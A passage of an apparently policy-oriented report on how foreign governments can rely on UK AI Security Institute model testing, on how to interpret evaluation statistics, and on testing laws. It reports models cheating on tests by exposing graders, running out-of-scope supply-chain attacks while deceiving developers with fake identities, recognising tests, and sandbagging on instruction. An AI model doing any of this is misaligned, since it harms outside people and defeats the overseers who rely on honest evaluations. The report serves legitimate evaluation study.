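A British report depends on several decisions that its foreign readers have no say in. The developer decides whether to share its model, and the AI Security Institute has no legal power to require it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that giving the institute this power would take legislation. The US government may also object to the sharing, by legal order or informal request. If the institute does get the model, it decides what to test and how much to publish. The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Mythos models showed how easily a report can fail to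 appear.

### Mythos from April to September 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the British institute published its test results on 13 April. The testers thought the model was a significant advance on earlier ones, but they couldn't tell whether its attacks would succeed against well-defended systems. Other European governments had almost no information about the model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only the German agency said it had held talks with Anthropic. The talks gave the agency some insight into how the model worked, but it had no chance to test it.

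In May, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. By then the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos and still had no access to that model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Decoder blames the lack of a European body that could deal with Anthropic on equal technical terms. This is probably part of the explanation. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff, but in the autumn of 2025 it had vacant leadership posts and rigid pay scales, and hiring took months. Yet OpenAI made its offer without waiting for the AI Office to improve, so the developer's own preferences must matter a good deal.

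Anthropic changed its position in late May after the EU lobbied it, and offered to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides spent months negotiating what kind of access ENISA would have, and the US government intervened during the talks.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily let American agencies test new models for 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used a compulsory power, writing to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was on general sale with safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted for approved users. The requirement applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Redeploying Fable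 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody.

Officials apparently feared that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow, that it had received only "verbal evidence" of it, and that other public models could do the same things. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, the company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in statute. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that the government had not published the letter and that most of what people knew about it was second-hand.

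The Commerce Department cited two legal powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows it to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows it to tell a company that an export needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of it reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, call it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreigner. The department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill that would give the department power over such use.

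An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The legal objections may be strong, but Anthropic complied immediately, and the department withdrew the controls after 18 days. A foreign ministry that relied on either model would have lost access long before a judge was likely to rule.

On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, according to MeriTalk. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

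Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only for selected American organisations. Anthropic said it would coordinate with the US government on extending access to its other partners, including those abroad, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The end of the formal controls therefore made no immediate difference to ENISA, which was waiting for Mythos 5.

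ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after the offer. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that the agency was testing it, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Anthropic had already released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, and gave it to neither ENISA nor the British institute.

Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that Britain did not get to test before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Britain lost the kind of access Anthropic had described in 2025, which gave government researchers several versions of a model during its development, configurations the public never saw, and internal security information. Anthropic had used their findings to improve its defences. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude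 Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the company to fix them before launch.

### Washington's request and its reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. The official justified the policy by saying "because they're American companies".

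The reasoning makes sense from Washington's point of view. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever has it first, and each additional tester is another place it could leak from. If American agencies repair their systems before anyone else gets the model, they have less to fear from a leak. Other countries would also benefit from repairs to widely used software. But American agencies won't look for flaws in another country's tax or payments software, and under this policy even a close ally has to wait for the model before it can use it to look for them itself.

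The request seems to have had no legal force. According to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, which recounts Politico's story, the companies had to choose between disappointing Britain and risking angering the White House. Anthropic appears to have complied. The request probably explains why Britain did not get Mythos 5.1, but this is not certain, because Anthropic had already withheld the model three weeks before the story came out and has not publicly given its reasons.

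OpenAI's conduct is harder to reconcile with the official's account, which described American review as the policy for "every new frontier model". Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, told a parliamentary committee in September that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. American testers may already have finished with Astra, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

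The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the restriction and that American developers could again share unreleased models with Britain. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded when Reuters asked them about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

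Argon is weak evidence that the reversal has taken effect, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. Narayan did not list all the other models, so it is unclear whether Britain now has Mythos 5.1. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days for the interruption is also uncertain. It matches the time between the two newspaper stories, but Britain had been without Mythos 5.1 since the start of September. The Indian Express noted that ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to anything beyond that model.

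Britain got its access back through persuasion at a very high level, which few governments could match. Narayan had lobbied for the change, and he credited a gathering of AI executives hosted by King Charles with helping to secure it, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

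Britain has since promised to share more. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he was opening the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants members to agree a compact on AI safety. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami.

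### What a third country gets from a published report

Suppose the finance ministry from the first section had read the British report on Mythos Preview in April. Within a week of the announcement, it would have had, at no cost, the opinion of skilled testers who had nothing to gain from selling the model. They confirmed that the developer's claim of a large advance was broadly right and stated what they had been unable to establish.

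The institute also publishes broader judgements that any government can use. In a letter to Burnham, which he asked it to publish on 30 November, it said current safety techniques have "significant limitations". It added that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. An official in Nairobi or Lima can cite that letter when a developer claims its next model will certainly be safe.

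The British institute's published reports contain only part of what its testers know. Some of their findings rest on information that a developer gave them in confidence, and the institute can test models with some safety filters disabled, as the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* mentions. Britain also doesn't reveal everything it tests. When a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 which companies had given the institute their latest models, Narayan answered that the government did not give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If no report on a model appears, a foreign reader can't tell whether the institute found nothing alarming, found something it chose not to publish, or never had the model.

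The report also doesn't cover the ministry's own payments software, because the British testers ran Mythos Preview against simulated targets. The testers are also unlikely to test a model's refusals in the country's languages, except through the international network's joint exercises, whose timetable the members set together.

Other governments also can't be sure that a British report will arrive when they need it. The April report came quickly because Anthropic had given Britain the model. Mythos 5.1 reached its approved American users on 1 September without any British tests, so a ministry that needed a British report before making its own decision would have had to wait without knowing for how long. The institute is a directorate of a British government department, and British ministers decide its priorities. Other governments can make suggestions, but the institute doesn't have to respond.

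Burnham's offer could help with several of these problems if, for example, it allowed other governments to send staff to London or commission tests on their own software, but he has not explained the terms. The institute would probably need a developer's permission to let foreign officials use an unreleased model or see confidential material, and the developer might consult Washington. Britain can help with methods and training much more easily, since it needs nobody's consent.

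A government with a few testers of its own can also test open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, open models comparable to Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. A ministry could run such a model against a copy of its own payments software without asking anybody. But criminals could download the model on the same day, so the ministry would already need its defences while it was still testing them.

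### One strong institute, or several sources?

The best reason to rely on a single institute is that few people can do the work. If twenty governments each tried to build a team like Britain's, they would compete for the same few recruits, and most would end up with a team too weak to interest a developer. Having fewer testers is also better for security. When the Commission was hoping for access in May, Politico asked what safeguards it was preparing to keep a powerful model out of the wrong hands, and its spokesman replied only that it would take the necessary precautions. A developer that has worked with one careful team for three years would understandably hesitate to start again with twenty others.

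Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that Britain's institute belongs to neither AI superpower, so countries that would distrust an American or Chinese report might accept a British one. They also think the institute has plenty to offer besides pre-release testing, such as its Inspect software and its research on how to verify what AI systems do. None of this depends on early access, so a government that had trained its staff on Inspect could go on using it in September 2026.

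However, an institute can lose its access to models, and every government that relies on its findings then loses the benefit too. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned that siding with a superpower does not guarantee a country the most advanced models in a crisis. The export controls came nine days later and applied to allies and rivals alike. In July, researchers from the Oxford Martin School told British members of Parliament that the country could not rely on continued access. The next day, the House of Commons science committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies", according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). A third country is more exposed than Britain because it depends on British goodwill as well as American permission.

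India's experience shows that governments without Britain's close ties to Washington have little protection against American restrictions on access. India was among the countries Anthropic meant to include in its Mythos programme, but when the US imposed controls in June, the company was still discussing access with a handful of Indian organisations and had not yet shared the model, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. India had no agreement with Washington comparable to Britain's long intelligence and security relationship.

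Voluntary access might also make the institute reluctant to publish findings that annoy a developer or the White House. The Mythos case shows no sign of this, and the November letter was unflattering to the industry. But a reader abroad would have trouble noticing if the institute left findings out, because its report would be the only one available.

Chatham House recommends that middle powers coordinate through the existing international network, sharing information about threats and bargaining with developers as a bloc. It argues that companies want both these countries' trust as customers and a stable world in which to do business. The EU is the closest there is to a test of this idea. It is a larger market than any single middle power, and in May both OpenAI and Anthropic offered it access, which no smaller country could have counted on. Yet it took more than three months for the EU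 to get a model after Anthropic's offer, and the White House could still delay access. Bargaining as a bloc can persuade a company to offer access, but it gives the bloc no control over American export law.

How far a government can rely on the British institute depends on what it wants to know. A foreign ministry would gain little by repeating British tests of whether a new model is much better than the last one at breaking into computers, because the answer is the same everywhere. But the British have no reason to study whether that model endangers another country's banks. For decisions that cannot wait, a ministry would do well to settle in advance what banks must do if no British report appears. It could, for instance, tell them to prepare as though the model were at least as capable as its developer claims.

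## What does it take to interpret someone else's test results?

A ministry that relies on foreign testers usually gets their findings as a few figures, such as a success rate or a number of hours. These figures are easy to misread. Three results from 2026 show what an official needs to know to interpret them correctly.

### Three successes in ten attempts

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had Claude Mythos Preview attack "The Last Ones", a simulation of a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that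 a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

A model that finishes three of ten attempts one month and six of ten the next may not have improved, because a model that succeeds half the time will sometimes get either result. A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the count reasonably well. For 3 of 10, the exact 95 percent interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. A model with a true rate of 7 percent would finish three or more attempts in ten only about one time in forty, and a model with a true rate of 65 percent would finish three or fewer equally rarely. For 6 of 10, the interval runs from about 26 to 88 percent, so the two intervals overlap from about 26 to 65 percent.

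Fisher's exact test compares the two counts. Between them, the two versions finished 9 of 20 attempts. If they were equally able, the nine successes could fall anywhere among the 20 attempts, which gives 167,960 equally likely arrangements. In 62,120 of these, the split between the versions is at least as uneven as 6 to 3, so the p-value is 62,120/167,960, or about 0.37. Two equally able versions would therefore produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. Researchers commonly want a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as real. The two counts alone are weak evidence of improvement, but they don't show that the versions are equal.

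AISI had other evidence that the newer version was better. The newer version completed a second practice network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never completed it. If the earlier version also had ten attempts there, a test that combines the results from both networks gives a p-value of about 0.07. If each version had instead made 50 attempts on the first network and succeeded at the same rates as before, 15 times against 30, the p-value would have been below 0.01.

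A small sample can be enough when the difference is large. On 1 December AISI published results for "Zero Energy", its hardest practice network so far. GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Even if Sol had made only three attempts, two equally able models would split this cleanly only about once in 455 comparisons.

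A finance ministry can conclude from the April result that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network without human help, once somebody has directed it to and given it access. A single success is enough to establish that. The ministry cannot conclude that a bank would fend off seven attacks in ten, because an attacker can try again. At a success rate of 30 percent, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 83 percent of the time, and even at 7 percent the figure is about 30 percent. The result also does not apply directly to a bank's network. AISI notes that its practice network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. All ten attempts were also on the same network, so a hundred more there would not show how the model does on a different one.

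The ministry also has to know which version of a model a figure refers to. Some sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos because GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On "The Last Ones", GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview but half as many as the newer version. In both comparisons, there were too few attempts to establish which model is better.

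### One model, 11 hours or 270

A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a 50 percent time horizon of ten hours means the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take people ten hours. It does not mean the model can work for ten hours without stopping.

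In June, METR (2026), which produces the best-known time horizons, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in a trial answer to expose the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score these attempts, and the estimate changed enormously with each choice:

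| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because, after excluding the cheating attempts, METR had no data on several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

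None of the three treatments is right for every purpose. A bank that wants a model to write reliable software should count cheating as failure. A ministry worried about attackers has less reason to, since a criminal doesn't mind if the model breaks rules. But a model that steals the answers to a 100-hour task has shown only that it can break into the test, which may take far less skill than the task. The ministry can conclude that Sol can do some software tasks that take people several hours, and that it often breaks the rules it is given. It shouldn't quote any of the three figures as Sol's ability or use them to calculate how fast AI is improving.

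METR did reach a conclusion about risk, judging that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgement on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, not on the time horizon. A careful reader would notice the change of evidence and ask about those scores. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says the company's review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information.

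Figures from different organisations also may not be comparable, even when they look similar. AISI publishes cyber time horizons for 80 percent reliability, which are shorter than 50 percent horizons for the same model and tasks. It timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI and METR also define cheating differently. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. AISI's definition, as quoted in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), covers any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to reach the goal. AISI found that Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of tests, but that rate isn't comparable with METR's.

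### Attacks inside a simulation

A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will download. In September AISI reported on simulations in which GPT-6 Astra, before its public release, was given a security task and limits on what it could attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside those limits in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

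AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity. That makes sense for testers who want to know what the model itself tends to do. But a bank that bought Astra would use it with the filters on and for different work, so the ministry cannot conclude that Astra would attack outsiders in 29 percent of the bank's tasks.

The rate also depended on smaller choices. According to Help Net Security, Astra often asked for permission to attack and received an automatic reply to use its own judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. A flat refusal might have lowered the rate. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked targets on the simulated internet.

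The AI Security Institute (AISI) considers the model's awareness of the simulation the main limitation. A model that notices the simulation might attack more freely because nothing is real, or behave better because it suspects a test, so a reader can't tell whether the figure is too high or too low. However, an incident that AISI disclosed in July provides some evidence from the real internet. Agents acted against real targets in that incident, which affected ten of 122 test runs. OpenAI's account notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use their internet access, and AISI lists this lack of instruction as a possible cause.

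OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reaches the opposite ranking, finding that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both results could be correct, because the tests differed and a model may do well in situations that resemble its training and badly in others. Six days after publication, OpenAI amended the card to explain which tests it had built after training, and added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. The card also describes outside tests in which Astra attempted supply-chain attacks, though the launch announcement left them out, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by a company that sells software security.

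A ministry may reasonably conclude that written instructions are not enough to keep Astra within limits, and that a bank using it also needs to isolate and monitor it. That conclusion holds even if the true rate is well below 29 percent.

### Why a failed test proves little

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from zero to 31 percent. Even a thousand failures would show only that the model fails under the conditions tested, and better elicitation might change the result.

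The amount of computing that testers allow makes a large difference to the results. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and testers usually cap the number of tokens per attempt. AISI uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens when it compares models over time. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of AISI's six longest tasks under that cap, and on the sixth as well when the cap was removed. On the practice networks, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and results were still improving when the models reached that limit.

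In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI explained that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test had shown little about its skill with industrial systems. Without that explanation, a reader might have told the country's power companies that the model couldn't attack their machinery. A month later, the newer version completed the whole attack.

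AISI's own predictions can be wrong. It spent five months building "Zero Energy" and predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI thinks the models' abilities probably exceed even the successful results it reported.

Models may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag a test undetected when instructed to, but the finding doesn't show that it does so unprompted. Models can also infer details about who is testing them. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an agent inside a sealed test environment identified the institute by name and one of the human operators.

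A refusal can also look like a good result. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at AISI tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants, and confirmed no cases. But two of the models often refused to take part in the research, and a model that declines a task has no chance to sabotage it. The result is therefore weaker evidence about those two models than about the others.

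Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. If a test's questions and answers were in the model's training data, it may recall the answers without being able to solve similar problems. This problem, called contamination, is a particular danger with public tests. A faulty test can also inflate results. In "Zero Energy", a mistake in the router settings let the models reach protected internal systems from the start. AISI disclosed the mistake, but a reader who missed the disclosure would overestimate how well the models can break in from outside.

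### What the testing institutes agree on

In its joint exercises, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has looked for ways to make results from different countries comparable. The ten-language exercise of 2025, described earlier, found that safeguards were weaker in languages other than English. A second exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. According to AISI, it covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

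The results of safety tests in several languages depend on how testers grade the answers. When there are thousands of replies, testers often use another AI model to decide whether each one is safe. Suppose 20 percent of a chatbot's replies are unsafe in both English and Kiswahili. If the automated grader misses a tenth of the unsafe replies in English and three tenths in Kiswahili, it will report 18 percent for English and 14 percent for Kiswahili, and the chatbot will look safer in Kiswahili when it isn't. Native speakers can catch this by grading a sample themselves and comparing their decisions with the grader's. A government with few machine-learning experts could do this check well.

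The members' statement of February 2026, which NIST calls a preliminary consensus, lists eight areas of agreement. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should decide a test's purpose before running it, match the elicitation to that purpose, and describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat them. They should also check the results for errors, for instance by reading transcripts, and report each evaluation separately. The other three points concern estimates of uncertainty, differences between languages and cultures, and headline findings that a non-specialist can understand.

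Official reports do not always follow this advice. AISI's April post gave a count, 3 in 10, without an interval, though a reader who knows some statistics can calculate one. The count is much better than a percentage alone, because 30 percent could mean 3 of 10 or 300 of 1,000.

The statement also left five questions open, and by July three members had published papers on three of them, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026):

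- Singapore's institute discussed how to test a complete system and not just the model inside it. This matters to a bank, which usually buys a product with its own instructions, tools and data.
- Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, while holding back details that could help criminals or contaminate future tests. Outsiders would therefore find it hardest to check some of the most important results, such as those on cyberattacks and biological weapons.
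- France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to begin with the decision that a test will inform and ask which results would change it. They should start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something.

The members had not yet decided whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability would lead to harm, or how much freedom a standard report template should allow. In July they also completed their first guidance document for outside evaluators, which covers choosing tests, comparability, elicitation and record-keeping. The guidance may make reports easier to compare, but evaluators don't have to follow it.

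### From a test result to a national decision

Britain's response to "Zero Energy" shows that interpreting a result and judging a risk are separate tasks. AISI established that two models could take over a small, hardened network under stated conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists some of these conditions: the network had automated protection but no security team watching it, some Windows defences were off, and the network used no cloud services, which is unusual for an organisation today.

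The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence, then had to decide how those organisations should respond. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. He still urged organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days, and to take offline any old systems they cannot scan, patch or monitor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. One reason was that the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones. AISI's test could not show this, so the NCSC had to draw on its knowledge of British networks.

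Another government could accept all of AISI's findings and still decide differently. A bank whose main payments program is one of those old systems can't take it offline without stopping payments. Its supervisor might instead order the bank to isolate the program, pay for a faster replacement, or accept the risk for a year. A statistician can tell the supervisor that 12 successes in 12 attempts are consistent with any true success rate above about 74 percent under AISI's conditions. Officials who answer to the country's own public should decide whether the remaining risk to the bank is tolerable, which depends on how many people would lose access to their money, how quickly the bank could recover, and what the alternatives cost.

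### Questions to put to any evaluation report

The questions below apply to both a developer's system card and a foreign institute's report. The last column is a judgement about the training a reader needs to ask each question and recognise a poor answer.

| Question | Warning sign | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| What did the testers want to find out? | The report lists scores without a purpose | Policy analysis and a basic understanding of the risk |
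| Which version did they test, and with which safeguards? | The report names the model but not the version | Knowledge of how companies develop and update models |
| How many attempts did they make? | A percentage without a count or an interval | An introductory course in statistics |
| How hard did they try to bring out the model's ability? | No mention of tools, token limits or prompts | Practical experience of running evaluations |
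| What counted as success, and who graded it? | No rule for cheating or refusals, and no human check | Practice in reading transcripts, and fluency in the test language |
| Could the model have seen or recognised the test? | An old public test, or no mention of test awareness | Machine learning |
| Who could change or block the report? | No mention of confidentiality agreements or review rights | Auditing or contract law |
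| How does the test differ from our own systems? | A practice network described only as "realistic" | Security engineering and knowledge of the country's systems |

Even a skilled tester can't always tell whether its results apply to the final version of a model. After AISI got past GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version, according to The Decoder. A ministry that read only about the successful attack would not know whether the attack still worked on the product on sale.

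Most of this training already exists outside AI. Auditors know how to ask who controlled a report, and a central bank's economists can calculate a confidence interval. Fewer people have practical experience of AI evaluations, but officials can get some without access to a frontier model. AISI's free Inspect software runs tests on open-weight models, and its free Transect tool helps evaluators follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the transcript. A useful first exercise is to run the same test twice with different token limits, see how much the score changes, and read the failed attempts to find out why they failed.

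## What can a government require by law if it cannot test?

A government that cannot test a model can legally require others to test it. For example, it can order the developer to run tests and hand over the results, or tell banks to buy only from suppliers that have done so. Such a law is useful only if the government can enforce it against the company it covers and officials can use the results.

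### What twenty jurisdictions have put in writing

Schwab and colleagues read the laws, official guidance, strategies and unpassed bills of their twenty jurisdictions. They recorded every provision on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models or checking claims about them, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They searched until 30 July 2026 and found 101 relevant documents containing 382 provisions. Where a full search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding.

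Testing accounts for 136 of the provisions, but only six of these are in binding law. Ninety provide for self-assessment, in which a company or agency checks its own model or system, and thirty allow for an independent third party (some allow either). Most do not say what counts as passing. Safety testing is the most common kind, with 21 provisions, but these documents usually give no threshold, benchmark or definition of failure, so an official who received the results would have to decide alone whether they were good enough.

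The rules on reporting incidents have similar gaps. Of 27 provisions in operation, 19 state no consequence for failing to report, and only six set a definite deadline, such as the six hours in two Indian cybersecurity guidelines. A company that only has to report "promptly" can dispute whether its report was late.

The study is a working paper with several limitations. Anthropic's Claude Opus helped extract about four fifths of the records, although a researcher checked each one against the original text. The team chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the results may not hold elsewhere. It built its categories partly from the EU AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them best. Because each section of a document usually counts as one provision, the totals measure how much governments have written, not how strict the provisions are or whether anyone complies with them.

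### Four ways to get a model tested

A government that cannot test AI models can require their developers to do so. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose models pose systemic risk to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills with similar duties, but none has passed.

Britain has the state do the testing, through an institute that cannot make a company change a model because of what it finds.

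Singapore publishes testing methods and lets companies decide whether to use them. Its AI Verify toolkit lists specific technical attacks that a tester should try, which is more than most governments offer.

The United Arab Emirates relies on authority that a regulator already has. Its central bank tells licensed financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. This guidance isn't law, but an institution that ignores it risks its licence. A government can also use its power as a buyer, as the Australian state of New South Wales does. Its agencies must assess whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception.

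For the finance ministry in the first section, borrowed authority is the quickest of these routes. It needs no new statute, and banks already answer their supervisor's letters. But duties apply only in the situations the existing rules cover. A model could fail badly without causing a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious transaction, and then no bank would have to report anything. The supervisor also has no direct authority over the developer.

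### The European Union's powers

The EU's rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission's power to fine these companies began on 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), along with the rest of its enforcement powers over them. The AI Office, which uses these powers on the Commission's behalf, can escalate in steps:

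1. It requests information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, list what the developer has to provide, and set a deadline. It must also warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. It evaluates the model. Article 92 allows this if the answers are insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts. The office may appoint outside experts to do the work.
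3. It demands access for that evaluation, through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.
4. It orders corrective measures. Under Article 93 the Commission can tell a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. It may first hold talks and make the developer's own promises binding.
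5. It imposes a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in revenue would face a maximum of €600 million. The figure of 7 percent that often appears in the press applies to banned uses of AI.

In principle this solves the finance ministry's problem of access, since a developer that refuses can be fined. But American law could still prevent access, because the Commission cannot waive a licence requirement like the one the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's newest models in June. A developer facing conflicting legal demands would have to choose which government to disobey. ENISA negotiated its access to Mythos 5, so that case doesn't show what a legal demand would achieve.

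The order to withdraw a model would stop sales in Europe, but the developer could keep running the model in California. An agent that escaped from a test there could reach a European server.

Even the content of the duties is disputed. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says the Act requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Schwab and colleagues read the rules as not requiring this. Article 55 doesn't mention outside experts, so Virkkunen may have meant the more detailed Code of Practice, which binds only the companies that sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

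### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August. In one set, it asked developers of general-purpose models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models already on sale. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office.

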